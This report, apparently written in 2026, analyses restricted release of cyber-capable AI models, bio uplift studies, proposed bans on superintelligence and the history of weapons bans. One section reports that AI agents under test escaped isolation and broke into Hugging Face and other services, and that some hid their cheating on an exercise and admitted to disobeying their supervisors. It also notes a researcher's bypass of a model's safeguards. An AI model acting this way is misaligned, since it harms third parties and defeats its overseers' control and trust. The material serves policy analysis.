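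*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither he nor Anthropic has explained the gap between 217 and 629. Garrity also thinks the project is shifting work onto the volunteers it promised to help. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability.

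Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. It also says that Anthropic lowered its count of reports in November after finding many duplicates. In October, the company launched a tool that lets maintainers request scans, but they still have to sort the results themselves.

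Garrity notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the publicly recorded flaws. The restriction may have given maintainers enough time, or few of the flaws may have been useful to attackers. Nobody has estimated how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI paused some of its work on its unreleased model Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model could exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity and plan complete attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety policy.

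On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to business users in Daybreak, its programme for approved users, and announced a version for paying ChatGPT customers that has extra protections. Both versions block the model's most advanced cyber abilities, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*. Even approved users therefore do not get all of Astra's abilities.

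OpenAI's Daybreak program gives some defenders more freedom through separate cyber models. Its Blue tier is for general defensive work, and its Red tier is for approved specialists who need to build and test attacks. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, by Shivam, describes the program's identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. In OpenAI's own test, the specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of requests for advanced attack work. The general model it was built from completed 2% through the Blue tier and 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards, so the Blue tier gives defenders almost no more help with this kind of work than the public gets.

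On 5 November, two months after Astra's release, OpenAI gave a small group of Red customers a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, and promised it to all approved Red customers within weeks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes the company as saying that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. They also developed working attacks that exploit 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA reports that the software's owners have fixed all the flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* says only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical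 findings with proposed fixes. The second account seems more likely, given how slowly maintainers have handled Anthropic's reports.

Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, but about half a year later a stronger model still found 81 serious ones. So the list of flaws defenders must repair can grow, although the formula above assumes it is fixed, and each stronger model may require another period of restricted release. Over time, AI could also help programmers catch flaws before they publish new code, which would give defenders a more lasting advantage.

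### Why a few months help less in biology

A lead of four to seven months could be very useful to a browser maker but would barely change a country's readiness for a pandemic. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average once someone starts work on it, and the repair can reach users over the internet. Defences against a new disease include vaccines, drugs, better ventilation and protective equipment. Even a vaccine designed in 100 days would still have to go through factories and clinics before it protected billions of people. AISI also cautions that the lag it measured applies only to cyber abilities.

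Restrictions in biology therefore have to last longer, or keep the dangerous ability out of public models. For general models, developers mostly rely on classifiers and on training the model to refuse, and they can make exceptions for vetted biologists. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its refusal training and run it without a classifier.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data for several small language models. The models kept their general abilities and didn't easily regain the missing knowledge when the researchers trained them further on relevant text. But they could still use such information when someone included it in a question, so filtering protects less well against a user who can search for the material.

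Specialised biological models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can help scientists design medicines and might help a skilled attacker design something harmful. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its open-weight model of genomes. In 2025 Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on some data of the excluded kind and found that it gained part of the ability it had lacked, though its predictions were still weak. Excluding data from a specialised model therefore probably increases the skill and data needed for misuse without preventing it.

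Open alternatives can weaken access controls on biological models. In May 2024, Google DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, only through a website with limits on use. By November, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. The case shows that a university team can replace a restricted biological model within six months, though it is an imperfect test of safety restrictions because DeepMind's reasons were partly commercial. Such models also need far less computing power than a large chatbot. Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models and found that only 3% had safeguards of any kind.

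### What the laboratory trial found

Access restrictions on general models rest partly on the fear that a chatbot could guide someone without training through laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) tested this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants tried laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

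In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate across tasks was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

This evidence is valuable because it comes from a real laboratory, and it counts against claims that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. Physical skill and patience evidently still mattered. But the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to detect even a large effect on the main outcome. Calculated from the counts alone, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot group's success rate runs from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times it.

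The models have also improved since then, and newer ones may be better at working out why an experiment failed and planning the next attempt. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could make better use of AI advice and are perhaps the more worrying users. No research group appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with models from 2026. For work done at a computer, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices with only the internet.

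### What counts as meaningful uplift

Many safety policies set their thresholds at "meaningful" or "significant" uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone trying to do harm. Based on these two studies, a developer could conclude that 2025 models provided a great deal of uplift or almost none, depending on whether it tested people at a desk or in a laboratory. The result also depends on the users' training and what help they could get without the model. Jackson and colleagues add that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it hard to use for setting thresholds. A company under commercial pressure can therefore choose the measure that lets it release its model, while a cautious company can restrict a model that adds little danger.

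The US government and Anthropic had a similar disagreement in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and write a demonstration attack for one of them. On 12 June, three days after the release, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone, including the defenders in Glasswing.

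Anthropic argued that there had been no real uplift. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but comparing it with other models is the right test. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic and several other companies have since proposed scoring such bypasses partly by how much they add to what people can already do with available tools.

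### Theft, and the cost to legitimate users

Every additional user helps the defence but also gives thieves another possible route to the model. If each of 200 organisations has a one-in-1,000 chance each month of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one does so within six months is about 70%. A page on the news aggregator FeedBagel, *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, includes a headline reporting that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. This is weak evidence because the page gives no details.

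A stolen account is a smaller problem than stolen parameters because the developer can close the account and may notice the misuse through monitoring. A thief who has the parameters keeps the model permanently. Restricted release also leaves the developer's own staff and test systems exposed to the model. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing.

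Restrictions block some requests from legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added after the June dispute interrupts ordinary programming more often. The Vanguard USA reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models without safeguards. Biologists working on vaccines could make the same complaint.

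The complaint is strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have, since withholding those mainly hampers people who follow the rules. Developers could reduce this problem by regularly comparing what their classifiers block with what the best open-weight model can do, and by unblocking the cyber work it can already do. They should probably be slower to unblock biology work, because defences take years to build and few attackers may have the skill to run and adapt an open-weight model themselves.

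## Banning the development of superintelligence

Restricted release can only prevent harm that a model would do after its developer decides who may use it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI was testing more than a thousand AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI thought it had isolated them, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They also got into four other online services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

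Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for answers to the exercise OpenAI had set, tried to hide their cheating, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. However, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and concluded in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be working out how the scoring worked. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and the discovery to 20 July, so the delay may have been closer to one week.

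Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from other companies' test environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta disclosed one case, in which its model hacked another company after somebody set up a test incorrectly and gave the model internet access.

These break-ins all happened during tests, so rules about who may use a finished model would not have prevented them. Mandatory testing before release, which 22 political leaders called for in September, could lead to more break-ins, because testers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

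The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Nobody has reported deaths, and OpenAI could still contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. On either account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents were trying to complete the exercise, so the attack doesn't show that a model sought power for its own sake. Stricter isolation might have prevented Meta's case without a ban. The disclosures also don't include how many similar tests ended without a break-in, so nobody can use them to work out how often tests go wrong.

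The delay in detection is more worrying than the damage, because a company that takes a week or more to notice that its agents have attacked another company can't count on stopping a far more capable system in time.

### Models that only their developers use

A company can also use a model without releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Its staff might use the model to write code, run experiments or look for security flaws, perhaps for months before any customer sees it. A law that applies only when a company sells a model or offers it to the public doesn't cover internal deployment, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

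A model used inside an AI company may have more opportunity to do damage than a public one. Classifiers screen the public's requests, but the company's researchers may need a version without classifiers, and an agent that improves the company's software needs access to that software.

The greatest concern is a model that helps to build its successor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce a system far beyond human ability within months or a few years. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. The whole loop could happen inside one company before that company released anything.

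Part of this loop may already have begun. An article by Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, cites METR's estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But much of a researcher's job isn't well specified, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, so the models are still a long way from building their successors alone.

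Regulators could extend a deployment rule to cover a developer's internal use of a model. But the rule would apply only after the developer had trained the model, when thieves could already steal its parameters. It would also work only if people could still control the model.

### The case for stopping earlier

Scher and colleagues would prohibit developing superintelligence. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read those numbers to learn what goals the system has or how it will act in a new situation. If a superintelligent system had goals that conflict with human survival, people might not get a second chance to correct it.

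The likelihood of this remains a matter of opinion. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. These guesses fall in much the same range as the estimates for nuclear war quoted earlier, so superintelligence could account for a large share of catastrophic risk.

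Companies have promised to stop if their models become too dangerous. Sanders's office lists such promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That is a little unfair, since OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August. But Anthropic weakened its pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each company might prefer that everyone stop but expects to lose if it stops alone.

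They also argue for stopping well before superintelligence is close. Nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability, so a limit set near the expected danger may be too high. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, so monitoring would have to be far more intrusive.

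### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would bar its members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or seeking to do so. Members would also have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with cognitive abilities so far above human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

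No inspector could safely test a system for superintelligence. The draft therefore limits training compute and treats anyone who exceeds the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. The limits are lower for further training of an existing model than for training a new one.

| Operations (FLOP) used in training | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
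| Up to 10^22 | Allowed without approval | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

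Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so a small group could cross it in secret. Reaching the upper threshold of 10^24 FLOP would take the same chips about five years.

The draft also prohibits some research, because better algorithms would make its compute limits, like any fixed threshold, less effective over time. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that would once have taken 10^24 FLOP would need less than 10^22 after about 4.2 years. A developer could then, without telling anyone, train a model as capable as those the agreement originally banned. A single breakthrough could shorten this period. The transformer,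 for example, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years' progress at the assumed rate.

The agreement would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or would make violations harder to detect. It would still allow specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm in one would suggest that someone had done prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes monitoring them more practical. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

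They don't expect states to accept all this at once, so their plan starts with measures that build confidence and make AI development more transparent, then adds restrictions as political support grows. This gradual approach is more realistic, but it involves the kind of delay they warned against. They thought the full agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. They also warned that once AI can substantially automate AI research, states would have to control how people run existing models. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, those controls may soon be necessary.

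### When a ban would end

The MIRI draft is meant to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might want a research field with years of success at making AI safe, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They might also want a single, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence.

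*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this problem by comparing eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them defined a point at which the agreement would have achieved its goal and would end. They mostly set rules for how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a compute limit, which they would raise in steps as the danger fell. A good condition for raising the limit would track the risk accurately. Members would also want a condition that they could check, that left them in control of their own policy, and that was similar to something that had worked before. The table shows how Finke rates four of the possible conditions.

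| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the risk | Easy to check | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Low |

The rating for incidents seems generous. As Finke points out, a safe record under the limit is little evidence of what would happen without it, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident.

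Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing the limit. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about that long. This notice period should give members time to stay ahead of an outside country that had just acquired the necessary chips.

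The two proposals differ on what happens if nobody has solved the safety problem. Scher and colleagues would keep the ban. Under Finke's plan, a country that thought it was ahead could refuse an extension after five years, and companies that expected this could spend those five years preparing to race. But governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement they can't leave, so a shorter agreement could prevent more harm than a better one that nobody joins.

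Some researchers think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve the safety problem quickly, and more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with the work.

### The bills in Washington and London

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want the United States to ban superintelligence permanently. They announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, when Sanders's office called the legislation "forthcoming". The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the formal introduction dates as 23 September for the Senate bill, S. 5493, and 24 September for the House bill, H.R. 10538. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and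 MeriTalk both treat the 3 September announcement as the introduction.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition in those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing chatbots arguably fit that description. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

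The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, which it generally defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. If read literally, this rule might prevent a company from retraining a public model to refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

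The bill would also ban AI that can do AI research. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and hacking into computers. The ban would apply to internal as well as external deployment, so it would cover models that a rule applying only to released models would miss.

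Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for intentional violations and some reckless ones. Some people could instead be banned from the AI industry for ten years. Courts could dissolve a company that broke the law, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the government could also seize intellectual property and assets connected with a violation.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in November's elections, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* had reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won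 both chambers.

The result improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law. Both versions are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to AI that improves itself, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

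*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September that a British bill also seeks a ban. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update*, published that week, listed no bill on the most advanced AI. The ban is therefore not government policy, and British bills without the government's support rarely pass. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Would the ban cover today's models?

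Schlangen's main objection is that the American bill would ban AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced it, they said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, two abilities on their own list of forbidden characteristics. METR estimates that AI has helped to double Anthropic's rate of progress, which might also count as "greatly" accelerating research.

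The sponsors could reply that they mean to ban some existing abilities. Casar said in September that the bill would "immediately halt" AI that can develop new AI in place of humans. But he also said that it would not pause all AI systems, and the list is hard to apply in a way that fits both statements. Almost any chatbot can write something deceptive, and a good programming assistant speeds up AI research as well as other work. A narrower rule might forbid AI systems from designing, running and interpreting a series of experiments without a person approving each stage, and a court could at least check whether those approvals were given.

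The word "superintelligence" is ambiguous too. A model that outperforms most people in most subjects may be much worse than a specialist in each, and the sponsors' summary doesn't specify which humans a superintelligence must outperform. Companies would probably argue for a comparison with the best humans. The MIRI draft avoids this dispute by relying on compute, though Scher and colleagues concede that its definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude things like spellcheckers.

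### What a ban could cost

A ban could also leave superintelligence to less careful developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if both countries stopped, another country might catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the ban worldwide.

Suppose that without a ban, a careful developer would build superintelligence first, with a chance r₁ of catastrophe. Under the ban, there is a chance b that nobody builds it. Otherwise a less careful developer does, with a higher chance r₂ of catastrophe. The ban then reduces risk if

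b > 1 − r₁/r₂

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a careful developer and 20% with a careless one, a ban must have a better than even chance of stopping everyone to reduce the risk. If the chances are 10% and 12%, a chance of about 17% is enough. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who share the same fears can disagree about a ban. Scher and colleagues think that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a careful developer would be almost as dangerous as a careless one. Someone who trusts the careful developer much more would want a ban only if it were very likely to work. The calculation leaves out any safety research during the delay, which would strengthen the case for a ban.

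The value of b is probably low for an American ban without foreign agreement. The bill requires the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but companies would have to stop development before any other country had promised anything.

A ban would also give up some benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" and argued that better AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Both proposals would preserve some of these benefits, because people could keep using most existing models and build specialised ones. But a specialised system may not replace a general one that can read the whole medical literature and plan its own experiments.

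About 60 million people die each year. If a ban delayed by ten years a set of treatments that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, about 60 million more people would die. That is 0.75% of the world's population, so the ban would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. People who put the total risk at 10% would probably accept such a ban, but people who put it at 0.1% should not. A permanent ban needs a stronger justification because the lost benefits would keep growing.

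Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralise computing and track researchers. They reply that building superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because as few as one to ten people might control it. That answer is reasonable if superintelligence is near, but if it isn't, people would live under surveillance to prevent a danger that might not arise for generations.

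Restrictions on research may be especially hard to lift. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would initially run the agreement's council, and both would have to consent to any permanent change in the agreement's limits. Either country could therefore keep a restriction in place after the other had decided it was safe to relax, perhaps to protect its own economy or military position. Safety researchers might also need to experiment on more capable models to show that their methods work, and the ban would prevent anyone from building those models. Finke's five-year term would force governments to confront this problem, but it could also end the ban before researchers had solved it.

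## What past weapons bans achieved

Rulers have tried to ban or limit particular weapons for more than two thousand years. No government has ever given up anything quite like superintelligence, but these attempts are the best evidence on whether states keep such promises and whether the promises change how states act.

### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth collected cases ranging from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. They included restraint without a formal agreement, such as when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided an arms race in anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. They counted an attempt as a success if states held back in developing, producing, deploying or using the weapon, so a treaty that states signed but did not obey would be a failure.

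Their summary has 44 rows, each with a verdict and a motive. The table below simplifies their wording and counts the verdicts by motive.

| Outcome | Sparing soldiers needless suffering | Protecting civilians | Limiting arms races or keeping stability | Other or mixed motives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Mostly successful | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
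| Short-lived or collapsed | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Failed | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Unknown | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 26 (63%) fully or mostly succeeded. This percentage isn't the chance that a new ban will work, because the cases aren't a random sample and the total depends on how they are divided. For example, five treaties on American and Soviet or Russian nuclear arsenals share one row, while gas and chemical weapons take up four. The verdicts also date from 2022, and New START, the last of those five nuclear treaties, has since expired.

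Rules meant only to spare soldiers needless suffering held in nine of ten known cases, but rules meant only to protect civilians held in two of eight. Most of the first group banned weapons that made wounds worse without helping to win battles, such as bullets that explode inside the body. The rules in the second group were meant to limit bombing, submarines and mines, which armies badly wanted to use.

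### What makes a ban hold

Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes by two things, how much states want a restriction and whether they can make it work.

They call the first factor desirability. States weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to bystanders, and the danger of upsetting the political order or starting a war. Military value usually matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the nuclear powers have kept them because no other weapon can replace them.

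The second is feasibility. States need a clear line between what they may and may not do, and they must be able to comply and to see whether others are complying. It also helps if only a few states have to agree.

Two legal scholars had already looked for patterns in the same history. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six properties that affect whether a weapon can be regulated: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether field hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight traits of successful bans. The banned weapon causes unnecessary suffering, strikes soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, isn't very effective, and has substitutes. The ban is clear and narrow, builds on earlier rules,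 and has support from the public and from enough of the states that matter.

Watts and Crootof both put great weight on effectiveness. For Watts, an effective weapon is one that reaches enemies other weapons can't, or that can win a war. Crootof found that most failed bans targeted weapons that were extremely effective and could do things no other weapon could. She doesn't think it's impossible to ban a useful weapon, and cites chemical weapons and perhaps landmines as exceptions.

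These lists of weapon traits are better at explaining how past bans turned out than at predicting how new ones will. With eight traits and a few dozen cases, it is easy to find a trait that explains any outcome afterwards. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's properties.

However, both scholars made forecasts about autonomous weapons. Crootof found that only one of her eight traits, an active public campaign, favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a specific treaty was unlikely to gain meaningful support in the near future, partly because states were unsure how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later, states have agreed only on non-binding elements, so the forecasts have been right so far.

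### Blinding lasers

In 1995, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No state is known to have used one in war, which makes this one of the most successful bans on a new weapon.

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a precedent. Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the laser ban required armies to give up very little. They could still dazzle enemies temporarily, aim weapons with lasers, and even use lasers to kill. They also understood exactly what they were giving up. Neither point holds for autonomous weapons, which can react faster than a person and operate where nobody would survive.

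It isn't clear that the ban stopped anything. According to Watts, the US Army was reported to have at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, but they seem to have been meant mainly to disable optical sights and sensors, not to blind people.

### Poison gas in two world wars, and in Syria

The 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles failed within months of the start of the First World War. Germany fired such shells in October 1914 and January 1915, with no effect. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German troops opened 5,730 canisters and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The gas injured or killed about 6,000 French soldiers. Britain and France protested and later used gas themselves.

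The First World War had reached a stalemate, and nobody yet knew how much gas could achieve. Germany also feared that France would use it first. For both sides, keeping to the ban would have meant giving up a weapon that might win the war. Gas did not prove decisive, and Scharre and Lamberth estimate that it killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's total deaths.

By 1939, states had adopted a broader ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Britain, Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but they used almost no gas against one another in battle. They had learned that gas would bring retaliation without changing the result. Fear of retaliation did not protect people who could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

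Fear of reprisal can't be the whole explanation, though, because it didn't prevent the bombing of cities. Britain and Germany both tried at first to limit their air raids to military targets. In August 1940, German bombers got lost at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and soon both sides were attacking cities deliberately.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the ban on gas held better than the limits on bombing partly because "no gas" was simple. A rule that allowed some gas would have left open how much, where and against whom. The limits on bombing left those questions open, because factories and railways stood among houses and bombers often missed. Leaders could also keep gas in depots, whereas their bombers were already flying every night. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that the Geneva Protocol helped by giving both sides a clear line, but wasn't decisive.

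The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further and banned production and possession, with inspectors to confirm that states destroyed their stocks. By 2022, states had destroyed 99% of the stocks they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention, mostly against people who had neither gas masks nor any means of retaliating. Restrictions on AI systems may fail in the same way if the systems' likely victims are a government's own citizens.

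### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally. Crootof notes that it had concluded they were of limited military use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling them.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a new, much larger biological weapons programme, which it continued into the 1990s. The convention had no inspectors to find the programme. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

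Scharre and Lamberth still rate the convention as generally successful, with some exceptions. That rating is reasonable if success means that armies rarely use biological weapons in war, but too generous if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe, because one large programme could cause a pandemic even if every other country complied. The treaty also seems to have changed little in either superpower, since the United States had already ended its weapons programme and the Soviet Union continued its own. It may have done more to discourage smaller states, but that effect is hard to measure.

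### Submarines

Russia proposed a ban on submarines in 1899. Other countries rejected it, and many delegates thought submarines would only be used to defend coasts. States instead tried to apply the existing law of naval war to submarines, which required warships to warn a merchant vessel before sinking it and to see to the safety of its crew.

A submarine could hardly warn a ship before attacking or take survivors aboard, because it was easy to sink once it surfaced and had no room for them. Britain made the problem worse by arming its merchant ships and telling them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

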